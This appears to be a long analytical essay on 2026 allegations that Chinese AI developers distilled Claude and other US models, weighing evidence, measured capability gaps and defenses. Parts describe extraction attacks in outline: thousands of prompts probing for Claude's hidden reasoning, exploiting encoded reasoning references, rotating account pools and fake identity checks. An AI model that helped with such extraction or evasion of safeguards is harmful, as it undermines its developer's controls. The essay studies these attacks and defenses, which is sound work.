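- A user of Kimi, probably linked to the Chinese military, who uploaded surveillance records about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally.
- An engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company, whose requests to Kimi contained internal code and working login details from several major Chinese companies.
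- An employee of a Chinese technology company who gave DeepSeek the specifications and strategic goals of an important AI program.
- An IT worker handling data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defense, whose requests to DeepSeek included working credentials for a government database.
- Engineers who used DeepSeek while building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police, including a tool that checked people's movements against police records.

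Xiaomi's recorded sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people, who wrote in at least a dozen languages. Many had used Xiaomi's models through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, though Anthropic found no sign that the material included Americans' data.

All these people had chosen a Chinese service, and their data ended up with an American company that doesn't offer its models in China or Russia. Anthropic's investigators evidently read enough of the data to describe where the cameras were. There is some reason to believe Anthropic's account because it is embarrassing for the company, whose model was receiving work from Chinese police contractors and a probable military user.

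Anthropic is less consistent about what the customers knew. It says Moonshot forwarded the requests "silently", but adds that it does not know whether Moonshot notified its customers. It first says DeepSeek did not inform its customers, then that they were "likely" not made aware. The companies' terms of service or privacy notices might show what customers were told, but Anthropic does not quote any.

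The charge also affects how people should judge Kimi. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), written for Taiwanese readers, points out that anyone who admired a forwarded answer was really admiring Claude. The ten-day figure comes to about 30,000 requests a day, but without Kimi's total traffic, nobody can calculate what share of requests was forwarded. Forwarding cannot explain results people got by running a downloaded open-weight Kimi model themselves, because their requests never passed through Moonshot's servers.

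### Tracing the accounts

Anthropic sees every request that reaches its service, along with the account that sent it, the payment method and the network address. The people behind a proxy service hide their identity, so Anthropic has to work out who they are from this data. In February Anthropic said it had done so with "high confidence" by comparing network addresses, technical data attached to requests and the infrastructure the accounts used. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

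Anthropic said that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronized patterns, and that request metadata led to particular researchers at the company. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic said that MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans, and that it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. It also said that when it released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

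In its September account, Anthropic again claims high confidence but explains less about how it reached it. It nevertheless describes the companies' internal work in more detail than network data could provide. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic probably learned such details from what the engineers told Claude about their work. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs, and Alibaba used it to develop the systems it uses to build its own models. Their requests for help with this code would have shown Anthropic what the code was for.

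This is probably Anthropic's best evidence of how its answers were used after they left its service. Otherwise, it can count requests and trace accounts, but it cannot watch a Chinese company train a model. Its claim that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 therefore needs more support than its count of Alibaba's exchanges, and Anthropic does not say what that support is.

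Developers share proxy networks with each other and with ordinary customers, so Anthropic must decide which company sent each request. Some of the accounts in the Alibaba case, for example, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic has not published its method for attributing requests or a margin of error. Mistakes could move millions of exchanges from one company's count to another's without changing the total very much.

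Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic said in February that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone", but it published only a description of the evidence. It could have added the kind of detail in its September review, which lists web domains, network addresses and app package names for a network of fake dating apps. Other investigators can look these up. The distillation cases have no such list, and Anthropic does not name MiniMax's alleged shell company. Anthropic may have good reasons for leaving such details out, since they would help the companies avoid detection next time.

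No court has examined the evidence either. Caixin Global (2026) reports that American companies have lobbied for government action instead of suing because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. A lawsuit would have given the accused companies a chance to demand the logs and challenge them.

Other American companies' complaints partly corroborate these accounts. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distillation since early 2025, and Google has published its own account of distillation attempts. But the three companies share information about such attempts, as Eastland reported, and Anthropic passes its findings to the authorities. Part of the government's advisory may therefore rest on what Anthropic told the agencies, which would make the two September accounts less independent than they look.

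### Where the accounts disagree

StepFun appears only in the government's advisory, and Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only in Anthropic's account. Some difference is expected because the agencies cover distillation of four American developers' models since late 2024, while Anthropic's September account covers only distillation of Claude since February 2026. The difference in scope explains the advisory's omissions better than Anthropic's. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that StepFun distilled four Claude models between late 2025 and early 2026, and that Alibaba was already distilling Claude in late 2025. Anthropic named neither company in February. It may have missed them or not yet been confident who they were.

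The larger problem is that the dates in the advisory's section on DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled 12 American models to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before most of the 12 models existed. Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out in February 2025. GPT-5, also on the list, came out that summer, and *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses its release as a sequel to the excitement over R1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the period the agencies give.

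The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, which DeepSeek continued to update, releasing V3.2 in late 2025. But the advisory also calls DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3. Of the OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models on the list, only the GPT-4 models were released early enough for the original V3 to have used their answers. DeepSeek may well have used those, as OpenAI has long maintained, but the rest of the list is not evidence that it did.

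The list for Moonshot has smaller faults. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models on it. One is GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so training on its answers is not necessarily unauthorized. The list also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana separately, although the second name began as Google's nickname for the first. These errors suggest that nobody familiar with the products checked the lists, which is a reason for caution about details that outsiders cannot check, but they do not show that the campaigns never happened.

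The agencies also repeat an accusation Kratsios made in July, saying that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Two days after the agencies' statement, Anthropic described Moonshot's campaign at length without mentioning Fable or K3. It said that the campaigns it had traced since February targeted Opus-class models, and that only one distillation case in the review had involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's, which Zhipu gave up.

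Anthropic does not deny the government's claim, and both accounts could be accurate. Moonshot might have obtained Fable's answers from a reseller whose traffic Anthropic could not link to Moonshot, and Anthropic says that Moonshot collected some reasoning traces "through other means". The government may also have sources inside China that it does not want to reveal. Still, Anthropic had good reason to publicize any copying of its best model, and it had just written about Moonshot.

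Moonshot would have had limited time to distill Fable. Anthropic disabled the model worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted it on June 12, and Eastland reported on June 25 that it was still unavailable. Moonshot released K3 on July 16. The claim could still be true, because developers fine-tune a model late in its development and might do so within weeks.

Moonshot's own publicity suggests that it had some access to Fable. The company said on its website, as quoted by CyberScoop, that K3 still trailed Fable 5 but beat the "other tested models" in its evaluations, so Moonshot probably put test questions to Fable or had someone else do it. Companies routinely test their competitors' models, and a record of such requests would not by itself show that Moonshot trained on the answers. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted researchers in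 July who said that nobody had produced evidence of distillation, and some of them credited K3's technical innovations.

### What Anthropic stands to gain

Anthropic sells a product that its Chinese competitors offer more cheaply. Eastland reported that private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June 2026 and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The claim that these competitors owe their quality to Claude helps Anthropic with both investors and customers. In its letter to the senators, Anthropic also asked for the government to penalize companies that distill without permission, clarify antitrust rules so that American developers could share more information, and keep its controls on advanced chips.

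These interests give Anthropic a motive to choose large numbers and alarming examples. They also make it less likely that Anthropic made up its claims, since a company about to go public takes a legal risk if it publishes figures it cannot defend. The government had no obvious wish to help Anthropic, since it restricted Fable and Mythos two days after the date of the letter. But it had its own reasons to accuse Chinese companies during a trade and technology dispute.

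The evidence is strongest for the basic events. Someone made tens of millions of disguised requests to Claude, in patterns that suit training a model, and several groups of these requests were traced to Chinese developers. The evidence is weaker on how many requests came from each company. It is weakest on which American model contributed to which Chinese one, and the government's advisory on that question contains dates that cannot be right.

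### The replies

The accused companies have said almost nothing. Alibaba had no comment for Bloomberg in June. Chen and Zhang (2026) could not get a reply from it for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* either, even though they write for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. According to The Next Web, none of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment. 林 recounts that after Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of forwarding their customers' requests, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not reply to questions sent outside business hours.

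Alibaba's silence does not prove the accusation, because a company facing possible sanctions has good legal reasons to say nothing, and a detailed denial would invite questions about its training data. But Alibaba does fight accusations it considers false. In the same week that the letter became public, it sued the Pentagon to be removed from a list of companies that allegedly support China's armed forces.

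The Chinese Ministry of Commerce replied instead. On July 27, after the accusation about K3, its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) said that the American claims lacked "any actual evidence" and any legal basis. Its one factual argument was that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for the charge to make sense. This would be a good objection if distillation were slow, but Anthropic says MiniMax took only a day to redirect its requests to a new Claude model.

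The ministry replied to the advisory on September 9, the day after it appeared. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, accused the United States of double standards because American companies distill Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers. Nvidia's researchers did distill models from MiniMax and Alibaba, but those models were open-weight, so the comparison does not rebut the charge of using false accounts to reach a closed model.

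The ministry rejects the accusations as groundless but also defends distillation as normal. These positions are compatible if the ministry means that Chinese companies distill only with permission, but it has not said so. Chinese officials had sounded more accommodating in July talks with their American counterparts.

Chinese state media have focused on the lack of proof and on American motives. Chen and Li (2026) wrote in the Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory "provided no evidence". The agencies did publish their findings without the underlying records, though the lists of models are specific enough that others could find mistakes in them. In June the newspaper had quoted Tian Feng, who said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" to stop others from catching up. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime,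 which Anthropic added to its list of distillers in September.

While some Chinese coverage was hostile, the financial news site 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026) reported Anthropic's charge about Kimi's customers without disputing or questioning it. It said that Moonshot had forwarded customers' requests to Claude instead of using Kimi, but left out Anthropic's count of almost 300,000 such requests in ten days.

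## How much of Chinese AI progress comes from distillation?

Even an accurate count of exchanges would not show how much the Chinese models gained from them. US officials think the gain was large. The NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' work. In the Reuters investigation that AsiaOne published in November 2026, a US official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

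The two sides are partly answering different questions. A model gets most of its general knowledge when its base model is trained, so distillation may add little overall. But it could still explain much of how Chinese companies are catching up, because the leading American companies have no stronger outside model to learn from.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported in July that Britain's AI Security Institute had compared open-weight models with closed ones on 70 narrow tests of cyber skills. The blogger scaling01 measured Moonshot's Kimi K3 on two indexes that combine many benchmarks (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). The most recent figure is from Bloomberg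 Intelligence, as reported by the state newspaper China Daily (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

| Chinese model | Measured on | Date | Distance behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's benchmarks | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
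| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Best Chinese models | Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison | October 2026 | about 3 percent |

The figures in months show how long ago American models had reached the same level. The two results for Kimi K3 differ because the indexes treat benchmarks differently. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The Epoch index instead estimates how hard each benchmark is, and assumes that a model's score depends on its general capability in this way:

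$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Fitting all the models and benchmarks together gives each model a single value of *C* without anyone having to weight the benchmarks by hand.

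Kimi K3 was very strong at coding, but on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. British and American government testers also found it well below the newest American models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak cyber results. That is plausible, since Anthropic says Moonshot collected answers about coding and tool use, and distillation does little to improve a model on subjects the collected answers don't cover. But a developer that trained heavily for popular benchmarks without distillation would end up with a similar pattern of results.

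Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap between US and Chinese models fell from 15 percent early in 2026 to 9 percent in May, and to 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. China Daily calls 3 percent the lowest gap on record, but it also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7 percent in March. These percentages depend on which tests are used, and they can't be converted into the number of months Chinese models are behind. All of these measurements were made before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

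According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones on the Epoch index by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Kimi K3 trailed by about five months, which is closer than usual but still within that range. The gap has narrowed much more on tests of agents and coding. American delays may also explain some of the narrowing; scaling01 thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their strongest models in July while the legal position was uncertain.

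### What researchers have estimated

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, is the closest thing to an estimate of distillation's contribution. It examines how a company can compete with rivals that have ten times its computing power, which is roughly the position of many Chinese developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

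Epoch AI tentatively estimates that training on a stronger model's answers can cut the computing a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If the saving were threefold, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power would still need a further saving of slightly more than threefold to catch up.

The evidence for this is thin, as Epoch AI acknowledges. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the apparent saving was several-fold on a science test but more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. In a broader comparison, Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other methods, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models do nearly as well as the larger models they come from, except on tests that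 require a lot of factual knowledge.

Nathan Lambert's Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* gives distillation a smaller role. Lambert, one of Olmo 3's developers, was responding to Anthropic's February accusations and concluded that distillation was not a crucial factor in the later stages of the Chinese companies' training. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect, while those of MiniMax and Moonshot could have meaningfully improved their models. But seven months later, Anthropic attributed more than nine times as many exchanges to Alibaba alone as it had to all three companies combined in February.

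After Kimi K3 came out, Lambert argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a teacher's answers help most at the start of fine-tuning, when a developer moves into a new field such as advanced physics. The answers give the student model a first idea of how to reason about such problems. The developer still has to produce and filter more examples and run a great deal of reinforcement learning, which takes up a growing share of the work, so Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time. Given the timing of the releases, Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher on Kimi K3, although US agencies say that Moonshot used Fable 5's answers.

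Beren (2026) makes a similar case in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that trains on other models' answers. American companies pay human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, often through data suppliers such as Scale and Mercor. Chinese developers get comparable material from American models because doing so is much cheaper, and Beren thinks they could hire Chinese experts if they had to. On this view, losing access to Claude would raise a developer's costs without stopping its progress.

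Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argued that independent Chinese developers distill because they lack data, and that China's big technology companies depend on distillation much less. As evidence, it noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the big companies distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign, though a company that distills heavily may still be able to manage without it.

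### More exchanges, better models?

If these companies' progress came mainly from distillation, one would expect those that collected the most answers to have the best models. The table compares the largest count Anthropic has given for each company with the roughly 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to distill R1.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Multiple of the R1 set | Standing of its models |
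|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | 189 | Qwen3.7-Max clearly below Kimi K3 in July |
| Moonshot | 23 million | 29 | Kimi K3 third in the world in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 16 | Not among the Chinese flagships that scaling01 compares with Kimi K3 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 15 | V4 Pro clearly below Kimi K3 in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 4 | GLM-5.2 also below Kimi K3 in July |

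The rankings come from scaling01's account of the Artificial Analysis index. Alibaba has by far the most exchanges but not the best model. Zhipu has the fewest, yet CAISI (2026) judged its GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, Anthropic had publicly attributed only 150,000 exchanges to the company, less than a fifth the size of the R1 set. Nearly all of DeepSeek's total comes from the July campaign, which took place after that release.

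This comparison is only weak evidence against a simple link between volume and quality. It covers five companies over different periods, and Anthropic can count only the requests it detects. The companies may also have used other American models heavily. For instance, US agencies say that Zhipu obtained billions of tokens from American models.

It is also unclear how many tokens the exchanges contain. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that MiniMax's and Moonshot's February exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion. If those exchanges were as short as the turns in the software tasks that Nvidia's researchers recorded, they would contain only 4 to 5 billion tokens of answers, about as many as the R1 set.

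The timing of Chinese progress doesn't settle the question either. By scaling01's calculation, the leading Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since August to October 2025. Large-scale distillation could explain that, but so could followers' ability to see which methods have worked for the leaders. scaling01 also selected the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, which could exaggerate the difference. And US agencies say the distillation campaigns began by late 2024, well before the acceleration.

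### What Reuters found in 300 documents

Chinese developers have described some of their distillation themselves. For its November investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to AsiaOne, these documents show that distillation has spread from university experiments to routine use in industry. Companies have written software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training material.

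In a paper from April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They then trained a smaller model to organize such work.

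The Chinese government also encourages distillation. In January 2026, eight agencies published a policy package for AI in manufacturing, and its guidance supports distillation as a way to adapt models for industry. Reuters found no government document that told companies to distill American models.

This is better evidence of how common distillation is than of how much it achieves. The examples involve small models or narrow skills, and the teacher models were well behind the American frontier by 2026. A project that trains a small model to plan programming work is weak evidence of how Moonshot built Kimi K3. Companies also have little reason to disclose any unauthorized distillation used for their flagship models.

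Knowing that one model was trained on another's outputs doesn't establish how much of its ability came from them. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines trained Inkling's base model independently but began fine-tuning it on material from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That fact alone doesn't show whether Inkling would have been much worse without Kimi.

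### What a teacher cannot supply

Chinese developers have also published methods they could not have obtained by asking Claude questions. Epoch AI gives two examples from DeepSeek. One is multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information a model stores about the text it has already processed, so the model needs less memory to run. The other is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used to train R1.

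In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times and a program scores each answer. Training then uses the following value for answer *i*, where *r* is the score:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and gets it right once, for scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer a value of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the right one more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. Some older methods train a second model to predict the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which takes less compute.

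In reinforcement learning, a model has to train on its own answers, because the aim is to change how often it produces them. Lambert points out that generating these answers takes up most of the computing, so a developer can't avoid that work by using Claude's answers instead. Beren adds that DeepSeek trained R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without worked examples to start it off, and that this was less efficient but worked. Beren says the harder problem is usually building many varied tasks with reliable scoring, which a developer has to do for itself.

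These advances show that Chinese developers can do original work. They explain less about why the gap has narrowed, since American companies can read the same papers. Epoch AI makes this point about new methods in general, and thinks the companies with the most computing power may benefit more from them. It considers distillation the most convincing explanation it examined for how companies with less computing power keep up.

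### The delays of November 2026

Beren predicted in June that Chinese developers would not suffer much if they lost access to American models. An early test came in the autumn, after OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distill. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, reported on November 26 that Z.AI had not released its next flagship, GLM-5.5, as planned that month. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation.

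Z.AI had hoped to finish the model by the end of the year. The same person said that the new US rule on overseas data centers, in force since November 19, could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

A week-old rule can't explain why a model that takes months to train wasn't ready in November. Safeguards might therefore explain only the first delay, of perhaps a month, and that delay could have other causes. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the existing model that Z.AI built GLM-5.4 on, and a developer can easily fall behind on a project that much larger. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on November 23 and says that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion weights. If that's true, the company was still making progress while distillation was getting harder.

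*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. The forecast is about chips, and the complete loss of access it assumes had not happened.

There is no comparable number for the effect of safeguards on Moonshot. Constantin writes that a person familiar with the company said the safeguards had slowed its work, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot evidently still wants to collect answers from American models, but does not need them from one particular company.

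All these reports rely on unnamed sources, and a company whose model is late may prefer to blame the US government. Taken at face value, the reports suggest that losing access to chips would set Chinese developers back much more than the safeguards have so far.

### Does distillation show that chip controls fail?

Anthropic argues that distillation makes export controls look weaker than they are. AsiaOne reports a concern that distillation could actually weaken the controls by letting developers build on their American rivals' abilities. In both arguments, a closed model's answers substitute for computing power, and Lambert agrees that they can. For a company with money but no chips to spend it on, buying answers is one of the few ways to get more computing power, and it is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

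The arguments lead to different predictions about the gap between American and Chinese AI. If Anthropic is right, blocking distillation should widen the gap. Tighter chip controls should widen it too, even if some distillation continues, because developers need chips to make use of the answers they collect. If distillation is an effective way around the controls, tightening them should change little while distillation continues. If Chinese engineering matters most, the gap should barely change when American companies protect their models.

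Moonshot's forecast fits Anthropic's prediction better than the idea that distillation is an easy way around chip restrictions. The company was still distilling American models in November, yet it expected each major release to take twice as long without overseas chips. Lambert also thinks restricting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to stop distillation, which looks almost impossible to prevent completely.

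But the controls may have looked weak simply because Moonshot had rented the kind of hardware that the United States was trying to keep from Chinese developers. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German report, cites The Information as saying that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. Kimi K3's success is therefore poor evidence that distillation can replace such chips.

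The two effects will be hard to separate in Moonshot's next model either, because safeguards and chip rules became stricter at almost the same time. Z.AI may offer a better test because it has begun running its own data center on Chinese chips, so it should depend less on overseas hardware than Moonshot does. Further delays at Z.AI would be somewhat easier to attribute to the loss of answers from American models.

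## Can a company stop its model from being distilled?

Jiang points out that a company cannot tell from a request alone whether it is meant for distillation. A mathematician may ask Claude for a step-by-step proof to use in a paper, and an AI developer may ask for the same proof to train a model. Leaving out steps would make the proof less useful for training, but Javaheri and colleagues note that it would also make the proof less useful to the mathematician.

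That leaves a company with two options. It can look for patterns across many requests that aren't visible in any single one, or it can alter its answers so that people can still use them but models trained on them learn less.

### Patterns across accounts

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that reach their limits immediately, and individual users who generate as much traffic as a large business. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists other signs from the agencies' advisory, such as accounts with similar registration and payment details, and thousands to millions of requests on a single topic.

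Anthropic combines account data with classifiers, which are programs trained to recognize attempts to extract Claude's abilities. When it is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts.

Counting each account's requests would not be enough to find these campaigns, as Anthropic's own figures show.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
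|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million in one day | about 860 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 in 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 in 10 days | about 6 |

Judging by the software tasks that Nvidia's researchers recorded, Alibaba's average account produced about as much traffic as a programmer who gives Claude 7 to 15 tasks in a day. The average Xiaomi or Moonshot account produced less traffic than a single task. Some accounts were surely busier than others, and some also carried requests from other customers, but a usage limit low enough to stop Moonshot would also have stopped almost every other user.

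Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organization behind a group of accounts before it acts, instead of banning accounts one at a time. But when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The agencies say that some Chinese companies have automated this step, so their systems switch to another route when an American company blocks one.

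Javaheri and colleagues conclude from the published accounts that companies probably detect campaigns only in hindsight. Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges with Alibaba over three months, so many exchanges got through before it acted. Javaheri and colleagues still consider detection the most promising kind of defense, because it could also catch misuse that doesn't involve copying answers, such as using Claude to grade another model's work.

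Identity checks make it harder to replace banned accounts. Anthropic can require them when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. But *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a supply chain that produces fake identity documents to pass these checks. When the fake documents fail, recruiters travel to low-income countries to find real people who will complete the check in person.

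An identity check also does little against stolen API keys, because the thief uses the account of a customer who may already have passed it. That customer may then be billed for the thief's use or banned. Other honest users have to hand over identity documents because their connection or payment method looked unusual.

### Sharing information between rivals

A distiller can spread its work across several American companies so that none of them sees all of it. Before it released GLM-5.3, Zhipu wrote a set of hacking exercises and collected solutions from the best model of an American developer other than Anthropic. Anthropic says Zhipu then used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade those solutions.

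The agencies recommend that model developers, cloud providers and API resellers compare what they see. In April, the White House said it planned a similar effort to tell American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese developers. It also noted that Google had reported an attack on Gemini involving 100,000 queries, which is small compared with the campaigns against Claude.

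Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already exchange some information about distillation. But SecureWorld points out that competing companies have no established system for doing this on the scale the agencies want. The advisory does not specify who would run one or what legal protection its members would have. Sharing also makes mistakes worse for customers, because one company's false suspicion could lead others to close the same customer's accounts.

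### Hiding the reasoning

The Frontier Model Forum calls reasoning traces a prime target for distillers, and the simplest defense is to withhold them. In Jiang's experiment, this worked for mathematics but not for programming.

No company can go that far with every answer, because customers often need to see the steps. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead hide the model's private reasoning and return a summary of it with the full answer. Customers are less able to check how the model reached its conclusion, but a summary is also less likely to expose passwords or other sensitive text that the model has memorized.

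Javaheri and colleagues tested how much protection the summaries give. They trained one small student on a teacher's full reasoning and another on reasoning that a weak model had reconstructed from the teacher's summaries and final answers. Immediately after distillation, the second student did worse. The researchers then trained both students further with reinforcement learning, and the difference on the harder mathematics tests essentially disappeared.

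They got similar results with two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. Reasoning summaries from Google's Gemini Flash 3.6 also helped a student model, but the researchers could not compare them with the full reasoning because Google had already closed the loophole they used to get it from the other two. They told all three companies about their results before publication.

Reconstructed reasoning can differ from the original and still be useful if it helps the student solve some problems it previously couldn't, because reinforcement learning can build on those successes. A summary therefore protects better against a developer that cannot afford reinforcement learning than against one that can. The Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused can afford it, though they are short of chips.

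The experiment covered only mathematics and student models with at most 3 billion weights. Javaheri and colleagues expect the same approach to work for coding agents, whose intermediate steps reveal a good deal. Nobody has shown that it works when a very large student learns from a frontier model's summaries.

Some developers have tried to get the full reasoning instead. Anthropic describes one developer that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for making it reveal its reasoning. Almost all of them failed, but the developer then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A defense that blocks almost every technique can still fail badly, because a distiller needs only one that works.

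DeepSeek and Moonshot exploited a feature meant for long conversations. Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task, so the API returns a coded reference to that reasoning, which the customer's program sends back with the next request. The two companies found a way to make Claude turn these references back into readable text in a new conversation.

Anthropic responded by introducing what it calls preserved thinking with Claude Fable 5.1. New API accounts can no longer change the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. An honest developer whose program edits earlier messages, for instance to shorten a long conversation, may have to redesign that program. Anthropic gives no figures on how much reasoning the change has protected. If Javaheri and colleagues are right about summaries, even protecting all of the reasoning would leave distillers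 with much of what they need.

### Answers that read well but teach badly

A company could also give customers reasoning that is correct and readable but makes poor training material. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, set two conditions for such a defense:

$$\text{Acc}(S_{\text{clean}}) - \text{Acc}(S_{\text{rewritten}}) > \delta$$

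$$\text{Acc}(T) - \text{Acc}(T_{\text{rewritten}}) \le \varepsilon$$

Acc is accuracy on a test, *S* is a student trained on either the original or the rewritten reasoning, and *T* is the teacher. The student should lose a lot of accuracy (more than *δ*), and the teacher should lose little (at most *ε*).

Their best method has a second model rewrite each reasoning trace before the customer sees it. A program finds good instructions for this second model by proposing several versions, training stand-in students on the rewritten traces, and repeatedly refining the instructions that harm those students most. The rewriting reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3 percent, while the teacher's accuracy held steady or, in many cases, rose. More capable students lost more accuracy, possibly because they learned the faulty reasoning patterns more thoroughly. That would help against Chinese developers,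 whose models are far stronger than the students in these experiments.

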